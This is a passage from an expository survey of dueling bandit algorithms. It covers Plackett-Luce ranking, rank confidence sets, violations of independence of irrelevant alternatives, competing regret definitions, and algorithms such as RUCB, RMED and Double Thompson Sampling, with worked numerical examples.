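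The inferred results don't distort the tallies, even though items 1 and 3 never met. With item 2 as the pivot, item 1 lands above it and item 3 below with probability 4/7 × 3/5 = 12/35, and the opposite happens with probability 3/7 × 2/5 = 6/35. So when the pivot separates them, item 1 is on top two times out of three, which equals P(1,3). This works because odds multiply under the Plackett-Luce model. In the earlier matrix with P(1,2) = P(2,3) = 0.6 and P(1,3) = 0.9, item 1 would be on top in only 69% of the separated cases, and the estimate of P(1,3) would be too low however many duels the learner held.

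The same argument applies at every later step of the sort. Ailon proved in 2008 that a complete QuickSort preserves the pairwise probabilities of a Plackett-Luce model, even though the rankings it produces don't follow that model exactly. With an unlucky series of pivots, a complete sort compares every pair, so Szörényi and colleagues stop it after a set number of duels. They prove that stopping early introduces no bias. Some pairs are left unordered, but when the sort does order items i and j, it places i above j with probability P(i,j).

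With high probability, the number of duels is at most of order

(K/Δ²) · log(K/(Δδ)),

where Δ is half the best item's smallest gap, or half of ε if that is larger. For fixed Δ and δ this grows as K log K. The paper calls this growth optimal, but the linear growth of the later tournament by Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues also holds for Plackett-Luce matrices.

To rank all the items, the learner runs the sort with a larger budget and estimates how many opponents each item beats. Once it is sure that one group of items ranks above another, it sorts the two groups separately. The bound grows as K log² K and depends on the smallest gap between neighbors in the ranking, since the learner must also tell poor items apart.

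In simulations with 5, 10 and 15 items and data from a Plackett-Luce model, the best-item method used fewer duels than three earlier algorithms, including the first one by Yue and colleagues. The ranking method needed slightly more duels to get the order right than Rank Centrality, which computes a ranking from duels between random pairs but has no rule for when to stop. Replacing QuickSort with MergeSort made the accuracy drop sharply on hard problems.

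A NeurIPS reviewer of *Online Rank Elicitation for Plackett-Luce* objected that the assumption was very strict and asked for tests with even a small violation of it. The authors replied that the model's status for rankings is comparable to that of the Gaussian distribution for ordinary numbers. They also thought that choosing any different model to generate the data would be somewhat arbitrary.

### How sure can we be of a rank?

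Readers of a ranking usually want to know how far off an item's position could be. In *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, Chandra and Xie (2025) explain why this is harder to determine than an interval for a score. Ranks change in whole steps, so the standard large-sample approximations break down, especially when two items are nearly tied.

A simple method from Klein and colleagues (2020) starts with intervals that together contain all the true scores with, say, 95% probability. An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. If the intervals for items 1 and 2 overlap but both lie above those for items 3 and 4, then items 1 and 2 could each rank first or second. For Plackett-Luce data that record only the winner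 of each subset, Fan and colleagues (2024) instead estimate the differences between scores and simulate how large the biggest error among them could be. They count one item as above another only when the estimated difference between their scores exceeds that error.

Both this simulation and most recent work on the model rely on a lot of data. Chandra and Xie give a guarantee that holds for any amount of data. They simulate the noise many times, work out which ranking each simulated draw implies given the observed results, and discard rankings that reverse too many pairs in the observed ranking. Their method covers partial rankings from a Plackett-Luce model and allows scores to be very close together.

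A dueling bandit can't use these intervals as they are. They require the items to be chosen for comparison in advance, or at least independently of the scores, but an effective learner compares good items more often.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the Plackett-Luce model, the ratio of two items' chances of winning is θ(i)/θ(j) whatever else is on offer, because the total score in the denominator cancels. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the model's central assumption. It also explains why odds multiply. If items 1, 2 and 3 are all on offer, the ratio of item 1's chance to item 3's equals the ratio of item 1's to item 2's times the ratio of item 2's to item 3's. Each ratio stays the same when only those two items are on offer, so the odds that 1 beats 3 in a duel are the odds that 1 beats 2 times the odds that 2 beats 3.

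Near-duplicate items are the standard counterexample to the Plackett-Luce model. *Deviations of rational choice* quotes a thought experiment by Debreu from 1960. A listener chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over one of a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5. A second recording of the symphony, with the same orchestra but a different conductor, becomes available, and the listener is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings. Under the model, the three scores must be in the ratio 3:2:2, so the probability of choosing Debussy falls to 3/7 and the listener probably chooses Beethoven. It seems more reasonable that Debussy would keep its 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings would share the rest. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

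An exact duplicate fits the model in duels, where the two copies never compete together against a third item. It ties with the original and does equally well against every other item, so the two can have equal scores. A poor copy can violate the model. In the earlier matrix where item 3 is a poor copy of item 2, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.6 and item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.9. Multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so the model predicts that item 1 beats item 3 with probability 0.93, but the actual probability is 0.7.

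*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) studies models that allow for this. The probability that one item beats another depends on their difference in utility divided by a distance between them, so a small difference can be decisive if the items are otherwise alike. The paper proves that a matrix fits some model of this kind exactly when it satisfies moderate transitivity, as the matrix with the poor copy does. However, a learner using such a model would have to know or estimate the distances, and could no longer infer the odds of one duel by multiplying the odds of two others.

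Experiments on people have also found violations that don't involve duplicates. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts that Tversky showed in the 1970s that adding an option similar to an existing one can change the odds between the original options. Huber, Payne and Puto later found that adding a decoy can even raise the probability of choosing an existing option. The Plackett-Luce model can't produce this effect, because a new option adds its score to the denominator and so lowers the probability of every existing option. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* points out that such effects rule out any model in which each option has a single value and improving a rival always lowers an option's chance of being chosen, so a different link function wouldn't help.

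The evidence from everyday choices is more mixed. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data (2019)* strongly rejects the assumption in two datasets of travel choices from San Francisco. But people who face different options may also have different tastes, and this can look like an effect of the options. When *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice (2021)* controlled for differences between travelers, the effect in the San Francisco data was no longer significant, although a similar effect remained in hotel bookings on Expedia. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice (2020)* found significant effects for hotels, sushi and one set of car choices, but none in two other sets of car choices.

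Differences in taste matter for dueling bandits too, because P(i,j) averages over users. Each user could follow a Plackett-Luce model while the average does not. The earlier example with three groups of users is an extreme case, because their averaged preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can produce.

Software can violate the assumption too. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial AI model that reads a text and returns a probability for each label on a list. They started with the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a paraphrase of the rival. The Plackett-Luce rule predicted that the correct label's average probability would fall from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, rather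 than the half expected if Jev had treated it as a true duplicate. A second model, which scores each label separately, came close to the Plackett-Luce prediction.

Most people who use the model know about these failures. Fang and colleagues attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience, but it also has practical benefits. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that the assumption lets researchers predict choices among many options from experiments that offer only two. It also lets them use whole rankings. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing (2026)* gives the example of comparing every pair of twelve algorithms eight times. Running each pair separately takes 1,056 runs, while ranking all twelve together eight times takes 96. If one algorithm then drops out, the ratings of the other eleven remain meaningful.

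## How regret is measured when two items are chosen

In an ordinary bandit, each round's regret comes from one arm. A dueling bandit chooses two items, which may differ in quality, and there are several ways to combine their shortfalls into one number. Most use d(i), the gap of the best item over item i, and assume that the best item is a Condorcet winner. In the four-item example, d(1) = 0, d(2) = 0.071, d(3) = 0.167 and d(4) = 0.3.

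### Average, worst-item and weak regret

When the learner picks items i and j:

- average regret is (d(i) + d(j))/2;
- worst-item regret is the larger of d(i) and d(j);
- weak regret is the smaller of the two.

A duel between items 1 and 3 has average regret of 0.083, worst-item regret of 0.167 and weak regret of 0. If the learner repeated it for 10,000 rounds, the totals would be 833, 1,667 and 0.

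Yue and colleagues interpret these numbers in terms of users. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to show a user item 1 or item 3. The chance that the user would have preferred item 1 to the item shown is the mean of 0.5 and 0.667, or 0.583. Subtracting 1/2 gives the average regret. To get weak regret, we do the same calculation but always show the better item of the pair.

Weak regret is at most average regret, which is at most worst-item regret. Worst-item regret is at most twice average regret, because the larger of two nonnegative numbers can't exceed their sum. A bound on average or worst-item regret therefore gives a bound on the other, up to a factor of two. A bound on weak regret doesn't bound the other two, because weak regret can stay at zero while they grow in every round.

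Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue that, when the horizon is known, the choice among these definitions doesn't fundamentally change the problem, because most methods begin by identifying the best item anyway. That is true of methods that explore and then commit. But weak regret can stay bounded, as it does for Winner Stays, while average regret must grow with log T.

### Four meanings of "strong regret"

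Many papers report "strong regret", but they define it differently. Yue and colleagues introduced the term for the sum of the two gaps. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) uses it for the mean and notes the factor of two in a footnote. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it for the larger gap. Chen and Frazier use it for the number of rounds in which the learner did not play the best item twice.

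| Meaning of "strong regret" | Source | Items 1 and 3 | Items 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gaps | Yue and colleagues | 0.167 | 0.371 |
| Mean of the gaps | *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* | 0.083 | 0.186 |
| Larger gap | Busa-Fekete and colleagues | 0.167 | 0.3 |
| 1 unless both items are the best one | Chen and Frazier | 1 | 1 |

The sum and the larger gap agree for items 1 and 3 only because item 1's gap is zero. Some papers avoid the term, such as *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which uses the sum and calls it regret. The first three meanings differ by at most a factor of two, which most published bounds ignore. The fourth can differ from them by much more.

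### Counting rounds as right or wrong

Chen and Frazier's measures are binary. Binary strong regret is 0 if both chosen items are the best one, and 1 otherwise. Binary weak regret is 0 if at least one is the best, and 1 otherwise. The duel between items 1 and 3 has a binary strong regret of 1 and a binary weak regret of 0. The versions based on d(i) are called gap-weighted.

Wang and Ding relate the two kinds of regret by checking how many of the chosen items are the best one. Let m be the best item's smallest gap over any other item. In the example, m is 1/14, or about 0.071. No gap can exceed 1/2.

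- If both items are the best one, every measure is zero.
- If one is, both kinds of weak regret are zero. Binary strong regret is 1, and average regret is half the other item's gap, so it lies between m/2 and 1/4.
- If neither is, both binary measures are 1, while weak regret and average regret each lie between m and 1/2.

Putting the cases together gives

m × (binary weak regret) ≤ weak regret ≤ 1/2 × (binary weak regret),

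(m/2) × (binary strong regret) ≤ average regret ≤ 1/2 × (binary strong regret).

These bounds hold in every round, so they also hold for total regret. In the four-item example, binary strong regret is between 2 and 28 times average regret, and binary weak regret is between 2 and 14 times weak regret.

Average regret and binary strong regret differ most when two items are almost tied. Suppose there are only two items, with a gap of 0.001, and 10,000 rounds. The learner can hardly do better than guess which item is better. If it picks one at random and plays it against itself in every round, its expected average regret is 5, but its expected binary strong regret is 5,000. The square-root guarantees for near-ties therefore can't hold for binary strong regret, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

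Binary regret still makes sense for measuring how often a user misses a favorite item, but it works poorly if the runner-up would have done nearly as well. All of these measures add up over the rounds, whereas simple regret depends only on the item the learner recommends at the end.

### Regret in utilities

In a utility-based model, we can replace each gap d(i) with the utility lost by choosing item i instead of the best item. The utilities in the example are the logarithms of the scores, so choosing item 3 instead of item 1 loses log 4 − log 2, or 0.693. A duel between items 1 and 3 has average utility regret of 0.347, worst-item utility regret of 0.693 and weak utility regret of 0.

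*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) also defines a version of regret that counts only the item the user chooses. This suits a shop, where the value of a round depends on what the customer buys. Users choose item 3 over item 1 a third of the time, so the expected regret for that pair is 0.693/3, or 0.231. The expected regret in this version never exceeds the average utility regret, because users choose the better item at least half the time.

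The ratio of utility regret to preference regret depends on the slope of the link function. Sharma and colleagues assume that this slope lies between two positive constants, λ and Γ. An item that is worse than the best by x then has a gap d(i) between λx and Γx, so utility regret is between 1/Γ and 1/λ times preference regret. With the linear link, both constants are 1/2, and utility regret is exactly twice preference regret. With the logistic link and utility differences of up to 1, λ is 0.197 and Γ is 0.25, so the ratio is between 4 and 5.1. In the four-item example, differences go up to 1.386, so the range is 4 to 6.25. For items 1 and 3, the ratio is 4.16.

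If the link is nearly flat around zero, λ is tiny, and preference regret can be low even when the loss of utility is large. Suppose a utility difference of x gives a winning probability of 1/2 + x³/2, for x between −1 and 1. An item with utility 0.2 below the best has a gap of only 0.004. After 10,000 duels of that item against itself, average preference regret would be 40 and average utility regret would be 2,000.

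With a steep link, preference regret can be high even when utility regret is low. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the link is the logistic function of 100 times the difference in utility. An item that is worse than the best by only 0.05 loses to it 99.3% of the time and has a gap of 0.493, while an item that is worse by 1 has a gap of 0.5. A learner that has settled on the first item therefore has almost the highest possible preference regret. Low preference regret still guarantees low utility regret.

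The ordinary logistic link also flattens out when differences are large. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) calculate that if utilities range from −5 to 5, one divided by the smallest slope is more than 22,000. Items that are worse than the best by 9 and by 10 lose to it 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, so duels against the best item hardly distinguish them. Utility regret is still at most about 20 times preference regret here, not 22,000 times, because even the worst item, with a utility difference of 10, has a preference gap of nearly 1/2.

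Chen and Frazier use a simpler conversion, multiplying a bound on binary regret by the difference in utility between the best and worst items to get a bound on utility regret. This works because that difference is the most utility that can be lost in a round. In their experiments on sushi preferences, they had no separate utilities, so they set each item's utility to 2(1 − P(1,i)), where item 1 is the best. The utility lost is then twice the gap, so "utility-based" regret in those experiments is gap-weighted regret on a different scale.

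### Which measure fits which use

Weak regret suits cases where one good option on the screen is enough. Chen and Frazier give the examples of a food delivery app that recommends restaurants and a streaming site that lists broadcasters. If a user's favorite restaurant is on the screen, a bad one beside it does little harm. Average regret fits interleaved search results better, because the worse ranker's results take up space that the better ranker's could have filled.

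*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) recommends average regret over weak regret when the inferior choice can have serious side effects, as in a clinical trial. Suppose the four items are treatments, and in each round two patients receive one treatment each. Giving one patient treatment 1 and the other treatment 4 has a weak regret of zero, although half the patients get the worst treatment. Giving both patients treatment 2 has a weak regret of 0.071, so this plan is worse by that measure. The average regret is 0.15 for the first plan and 0.071 for the second, which reverses the order.

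Average regret lets one patient's benefit offset another's harm. It is slightly lower when one patient gets treatment 1 and the other gets treatment 4 (0.15) than when both get treatment 3 (0.167). Worst-item regret is lower when both get treatment 3 (0.167 versus 0.3). Which measure is right depends on whether the trial should minimize total harm or protect whichever patient does worse, which can't be determined from the preference matrix.

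None of these measures accounts for how severe the harm is. Two treatments may have the same gap because each does worse than the best one 60% of the time, even though one causes a mild headache and the other occasionally kills a patient. Utility regret doesn't help if the utilities come from the duels, because equal winning probabilities against the best treatment imply equal losses of utility. Researchers would have to measure severity separately.

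### The only free choice is a self-duel

Average regret is zero only if both gaps are zero, and only the best item has a gap of zero. To reach zero regret, the learner therefore has to play the best item against itself. In practice, as Ailon and colleagues point out, a search engine would show the best ranker's results as a single list. Users get the best possible results, but the learner gets no information.

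Every duel between two different items has average regret of at least m/2, which is 1/28 in the example. If a learner's average regret totals 50 after 10,000 rounds, at most 28 × 50 = 1,400 of those rounds were duels between different items. Only these duels provide information, so if regret grows only with log T, the share of informative rounds shrinks toward zero. A successful learner therefore ends up dueling an item against itself in almost every round, and those duels won't reveal a later change in users' preferences.

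With weak regret, the learner can keep testing other items against the best one without adding regret, and some algorithms are designed to exploit this. If an item cannot duel itself, no choice has zero average regret. Best-competitor regret is designed for that case and compares each chosen item with the strongest opponent it was allowed to face.

### Can a learner reduce a regret it never sees?

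A duel doesn't reveal the regret it adds, so one might object that the learner is judged on something it cannot observe. Ailon and colleagues describe the reward and the feedback as "decoupled".

Problems of this kind are called partial monitoring, and *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (Gajane and Urvoy, 2015) examines how serious the objection is. In its model, every item has a hidden value of 0 or 1 in each round, and the learner's reward is the mean value of the two items it picks. A duel shows only which item has the higher value, or that they tie. Every duel is a tie if all items have value 0, and also if all have value 1, but the reward is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The learner therefore can't determine its reward from duels, however many it runs.

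But regret depends only on differences in earnings, which the learner can estimate from duels. For example, picking items 1 and 3 instead of items 3 and 4 changes earnings by half the value of item 1 minus half the value of item 4, because item 3 contributes equally to both pairs. In this model, that difference is +1/2 if item 1 beats item 4, −1/2 if it loses, and 0 if they tie. The learner can estimate the average difference by repeating the duel between items 1 and 4. For two pairs with no item in common, it can add up two such differences.

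The learner must also be able to get this information without adding much regret. In some partial monitoring problems, the only informative choices are clearly bad ones, and regret has to grow as T^(2/3). In others, no choice is informative enough, and regret grows in proportion to T. A dueling learner that can't decide between self-duels of items 1 and 2 can play them against each other. If the two are tied for best, this duel adds no regret, and it would also show if one were ahead. Gajane and Urvoy prove that regret in their model can therefore be kept to about √T, even if the values change arbitrarily from round to round. In 2009, Yue and colleagues could cite only a general T^(2/3) guarantee for such environments.

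A general partial monitoring algorithm is still inefficient because it treats each pair as a separate action, and 100 items form 5,050 pairs, counting self-duels. The best general guarantees that Gajane and Urvoy list grow as K√T. REX3, an algorithm they helped design specifically for duels, has a guarantee that grows as √(KT), which is ten times smaller for 100 items, ignoring constants and logarithms.

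## Algorithms that settle on a single best item

A learner must try inferior items for some rounds before it can settle on dueling the best item against itself, and there is a lower bound on the regret it incurs in those rounds.

### The least regret a learner can have

An item that loses to any other item can't be the Condorcet winner, so the learner needs to establish only one defeat for each inferior item. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, calculate the lowest regret at which this is possible. A duel between an inferior item i and an item j that beats it has average regret (d(i) + d(j))/2. The information it provides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(i,j) and 1/2. If p stands for P(i,j), this is

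kl(p, 1/2) = p·log(2p) + (1 − p)·log(2(1 − p)).

This is how much one duel raises, on average, the log odds that i wins with probability p rather than 1/2. It is zero for a tie and close to twice the squared gap when the gap is small.

The learner needs about log T units of information against each inferior item, and the cheapest opponent is the one with the lowest ratio of regret to information. For large T, the total regret is therefore at least about

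log T × the sum, over all inferior items i, of the smallest value of (d(i) + d(j)) / (2·kl(P(i,j), 1/2)) among the items j that beat i.

The bound applies to any learner whose regret, on every preference matrix, grows more slowly than every positive power of T. This condition excludes a learner that always plays item 1, which does well only when item 1 is best.

The proof compares the true matrix with a second one, in which item i narrowly beats every item that it loses to or ties with in the true matrix. A good learner must play item i against itself in nearly every round under the second matrix and hardly ever under the true one. It can distinguish the two matrices only through duels between i and those other items. If those duels gave it much less than log T units of information, it would confuse the matrices too often, and its regret under the second would grow too fast.

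If the true matrix has a total ordering, so does the second one, with item i moved to the top. Knowing that a ranking exists therefore doesn't lower the bound. But the second matrix usually violates strong stochastic transitivity, so a learner that can rely on that condition might do better.

In the four-item example, item 1 is the cheapest opponent for each of the others:

| Inferior item | Regret per duel with item 1 | Information per duel | Regret per unit of log T |
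|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 3.49 |
| Item 3 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 1.47 |
| Item 4 | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.78 |

The total is 5.74·log T, or about 53 for 10,000 rounds and 79 for a million. Item 2 accounts for most of it. Each duel between items 1 and 2 adds little regret, but the learner needs about 900 of them in 10,000 rounds, compared with 163 for item 3 and 48 for item 4.

### When another opponent is cheaper

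The best item isn't always the best opponent. Suppose item 1 beats item i with probability 0.51, item 2 beats item i with probability 0.9, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.6. A duel between items 1 and i has an average regret of 0.005 and provides 0.0002 units of information, so the regret per unit of information is 25. A duel between items 2 and i has 11 times as much regret, 0.055, but provides 0.368 units of information, so the regret per unit is about 0.15.

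With 10,000 rounds, the learner can rule out item i in about 25 duels against item 2, with a total regret of 1.4. Using item 1 instead would take about 46,000 duels, more than the number of rounds. The formula would give a regret of 230 for those duels, but a gap of 0.01 can add at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. The lower bound describes long games and can be very inaccurate in short ones when a gap is tiny.

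Strong stochastic transitivity removes this effect because it ensures that no opponent beats item i more often than item 1 does. Dueling item i against item 1 therefore provides at least as much information as dueling it against any other opponent. It also has no more regret, since d(1) = 0, so no other opponent can provide the same information with less regret.

Even without strong transitivity, an opponent other than the best item has to be much more informative to justify its extra regret. If item 1 beats both item 2 and item 3 with probability 0.7, testing item 3 against item 2 leads to less total regret than testing it against item 1 only if item 2 wins nearly 80% of their duels. Komiyama and colleagues found that, among six rankers from arXiv's search engine, the best ranker was the opponent that led to the least regret for all the others. Among groups of 16 rankers from a Microsoft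 dataset, another opponent sometimes led to less regret, but the difference was under 1.2% on average.

### Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean

The earliest algorithms explore until one item is left and then commit to it for the rest of the game. Yue and colleagues proposed Interleaved Filter, which assumes a total ordering, strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. Like Winner Stays, it has a current champion, but it tests the champion against all the remaining items in parallel:

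1. It picks a random item as champion and duels it against each remaining item in turn, over and over.
2. It drops an item once the confidence interval for their match shows that the champion is better.
3. If an interval shows that another item is better than the champion, that item takes over. The algorithm discards the old champion and starts its counts again from zero.
4. It stops when only the champion is left.

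Whenever the champion changes, an improved version called Interleaved Filter 2 drops every item that has lost more duels than it has won against the outgoing champion, even if the confidence interval for that match still includes 1/2. Under strong transitivity, any item better than the new champion would beat the old one by at least as much as the new champion does, so it is unlikely to have a losing record against the old champion. With this pruning, the expected regret satisfies the (K/gap)·log T bound given earlier. The bound for the original version has an extra factor of log K, but it holds with high probability and not just on average.

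Interleaved Filter's regret depends on the first champion. In the four-item example with 10,000 rounds, suppose each match ends when the half-width of its interval equals the true gap. If item 1 is the first champion, it eliminates item 4 after about 133 duels, item 3 after 431 and item 2 after 2,350, for a total regret of about 140. If item 3 is the first champion, item 1 takes about 431 duels to replace it, and during that time item 3 also plays 431 duels against each of items 2 and 4. Item 1 then needs 2,350 more duels to eliminate item 2, and the total regret is about 270. Both totals are well above the 53 from the lower bound.

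*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) introduces Beat the Mean, an algorithm that compares items with random opponents instead of a champion. In each round, it takes the remaining item with the fewest recorded duels and compares it with a random remaining item. The result counts only toward the first item's record, so each record estimates how often an item beats a randomly chosen remaining item, itself included. In the four-item example, these rates are 0.635, 0.570, 0.475 and 0.321. When the best and worst records are far enough apart, the algorithm drops the item with the worst record and deletes every duel that involved it, so that the other records reflect only the remaining items.

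It drops only the item with the lowest average because, without strong transitivity, the best item may not have the highest average. In the earlier matrix where item 3 is a poor copy of item 2, items 1 and 2 both average 0.6, because item 2 beats its copy so often. Item 3 averages 0.3. After item 3 is dropped, item 1 leads item 2 by 0.55 to 0.45.

Beat the Mean assumes a total ordering and the triangle inequality, but it needs only the relaxed form of strong transitivity with the factor γ. This relaxation matters for real search engines. Among the six arXiv rankers, the best beat the fourth by a gap of 0.04 and the second beat the fourth by 0.06, so γ is 1.5. When γ = 1, the regret bound has the same order as Interleaved Filter's and holds with high probability.

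Yue and Joachims compared the two algorithms in simulations with up to 500 items and 10 billion rounds. With γ = 1, the average regret of both grew in proportion to K, but Interleaved Filter's varied much more between runs. With γ = 1.3, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than K, while Beat the Mean's did not. Yue and Joachims designed the simulated matrices to be hard for Interleaved Filter. Each item lost most clearly to the one just above it, so a new champion often ranked only one place above the old one.

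Both algorithms must know the horizon in advance to set their confidence levels, and Beat the Mean must also know γ.

### Relative upper confidence bounds

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) presents RUCB, an algorithm that needs neither the horizon nor a ranking of the arms. It assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. RUCB applies a standard rule for ordinary bandits, which is to play the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. This rule favors arms that have done well and arms that the learner has rarely tried.

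For each pair, RUCB computes an optimistic estimate of how often i beats j,

u(i,j) = (share of duels that i has won against j) + √(α·log t / n(i,j)),

where t is the current round, n(i,j) is the number of duels between them, and α is a constant above 1/2. By convention, u(i,i) = 1/2. The algorithm picks the two items in different ways:

1. For the first item, it looks for one that could still be the Condorcet winner, meaning that its optimistic estimate against every other item is at least 1/2. If there are several, it chooses among them at random, with a preference for its previous favorite.
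2. For the second item, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate against the first.

Suppose the first item is item 1. As long as another item's estimate against item 1 is above 1/2, the algorithm plays item 1 against that item. Once all the other items' estimates fall below 1/2, item 1's estimate against itself is the highest, so the algorithm plays item 1 against itself. The log t term keeps growing during these self-duels, so another item's estimate occasionally rises above 1/2 and the algorithm tests that item again. Because of this retesting, the algorithm doesn't need to know when the game will end.

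With α = 0.51 and 10,000 rounds, item 4's estimate against item 1 typically falls below 1/2 after about 52 duels, item 3's after 169 and item 2's after 921. The lower bound gives only slightly smaller figures of 48, 163 and 900, so most of RUCB's excess regret must come from other duels, which it plays before it settles on item 1.

The main theoretical difficulty is also limiting duels between inferior items. If every pair needed log T duels, regret would grow as K² log T, which was the first bound for RUCB. According to Komiyama and colleagues, Zoghi's group reduced this to K log T in 2014 by adding the random choice of the first item. The newer bound also depends on the inverse square of the smallest gap, so it is weak when two items are nearly tied. Zoghi and colleagues report that RUCB greatly outperformed earlier methods on data from a search application.

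### Relative minimum empirical divergence

Komiyama and colleagues designed RMED to match their lower bound. It adds up all the evidence that an item is not the Condorcet winner, rather than checking each pair separately. For each opponent currently ahead of item i, RMED multiplies the number of duels between the two by kl(share won by i, 1/2). The evidence against i is the sum of these products.

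If item 4 has won 20 of 100 duels against item 1, the evidence against it is 100 × 0.193, or 19.3. If item 2 has won 43 of 100 duels against item 1, the evidence against it is only about 1. An item that is ahead of every opponent has no evidence against it. The likelihood that an item is the winner is roughly e raised to minus the evidence against it.

RMED takes the item with the least evidence against it as its favorite. An item remains a candidate if the evidence against it exceeds the favorite's by no more than log t plus a constant that depends on K. In round 10,000, log t is 9.2. With the constant from the experiments, which is about 1.2 for four items, item 4 is no longer a candidate and item 2 still is. The algorithm goes through the candidates in turn and chooses an opponent for each:

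- If the favorite is ahead of the candidate, or if no item is, the opponent is the favorite.
- Otherwise, the opponent is the item against which the candidate has done worst.

When the favorite's own turn comes and no other item is ahead of it, this rule produces a self-duel.

This version, RMED1, has regret that matches the lower bound in long games, including the constant, provided that comparing each other item with the winner rules it out with the least regret. It can perform poorly when that isn't the case. Komiyama and colleagues constructed a matrix in which item 1 beats each of three others 60% of the time, while those three beat one another in a cycle 90% of the time. Ruling out an item adds 2.48·log T of regret when it is compared with item 1, but only 0.27·log T when it is compared with the item that beats it 90% of the time.

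RMED2 handles this by estimating which opponent has the lowest ratio of regret to information. It tries every pair a number of times that grows only as log log t, and then mostly uses the opponent with the lowest estimate. It occasionally uses the favorite instead, in case the estimate is wrong. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a variant with a known horizon matches the lower bound for any matrix with a Condorcet winner. They believe the same is true of RMED2 but have not proved it.

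The experiments used search rankers, sushi preferences and artificial matrices. RMED1 had less than half of RUCB's regret in every case except the cyclic one. RMED2 did much better there, but RMED1 beat it in all the others, so RMED2's extra exploration to estimate the lowest-regret opponent was rarely worthwhile. The constant that depends on K also mattered. When it was set to zero, regret was about 100 times as high with 128 rankers as with 16.

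### Double Thompson Sampling

In a 1933 paper on clinical trials, Thompson proposed a way of choosing treatments. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each treatment's success rate, draws one random value from each, and uses the treatment with the highest draw. A treatment with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again.

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, adapt this to pairs. For each pair, the learner keeps a beta distribution for P(i,j), which starts out uniform and narrows around the observed share of wins. Each round has two independent sets of draws:

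1. The learner draws a value for every entry of the preference matrix and picks the item that beats the most others in this random matrix. It considers only items that could still beat the most others according to RUCB's optimistic estimates.
2. It draws new values for how often each item beats the first one, with the first item's own value fixed at 1/2. It picks the highest, leaving out any item that has already been shown to beat the first one.

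Suppose the first item is item 1, and item 2 has won 43 of 100 duels against it. Item 2's draw exceeds 1/2 about 8% of the time, so it still gets an occasional duel. If item 4 has won only 20 of 100 duels against item 1, its draw almost never exceeds 1/2. When every draw is below 1/2, the learner plays item 1 against itself.

The restriction in the first step keeps the learner from getting stuck on the wrong item. Suppose item 1 beats every other item with probability 0.501, and item 2 always beats everything except item 1. In a random matrix, item 2 will almost always beat nearly all the others, while item 1 will often lose to about half of them. Without the restriction, the learner could keep choosing item 2 first for a very long time. With it, duels between the two items eventually show that item 2 loses to item 1 more often than it wins, and the learner stops choosing item 2 first.

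Wu and Liu prove a regret bound of order K log T + K² log log T for Double Thompson Sampling when the matrix has a Condorcet winner and no ties. They measure regret by how many items the chosen ones beat, but the proof limits the number of duels that involve an inferior item, so a bound of the same order holds for average regret. The constant in front of log T is larger than RMED's, but Double Thompson Sampling had lower regret than RMED1 in an experiment with five rankers from the Microsoft dataset. Regret grew at similar rates for both algorithms, but Double Thompson Sampling reached its final rate sooner. An asymptotically optimal constant is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm will have lower regret over a realistic number of duels. Wu and Liu also report that the restriction in the first step seldom removed an item in practice.

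### Two bandit learners playing each other

The methods so far adapt ideas from ordinary bandits to pairs. Ailon and colleagues instead looked for a way to use existing bandit algorithms without changing them. They proposed three schemes, all for utility-based models:

- Doubler divides the game into stretches that double in length. A bandit algorithm chooses the second item of each pair. The first item is a random one from the algorithm's choices in the previous stretch.
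- MultiSBM has a separate bandit algorithm for each item. The second item from the last round becomes the first item in this one, and its algorithm picks an opponent.
- Sparring has only two bandit algorithms, one for each side of the duel. Each picks an item, and the one whose item wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0.

Ailon and colleagues proved regret bounds for Doubler and MultiSBM. Sparring did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture how well it performs in general. Standard bandit guarantees assume each arm has a fixed average payoff, but in sparring, an item's chance of winning depends on the opponent, which changes as the other side learns. For example, item 3 wins two thirds of its duels while the other side plays item 4, but only one third after the other side switches to item 1.

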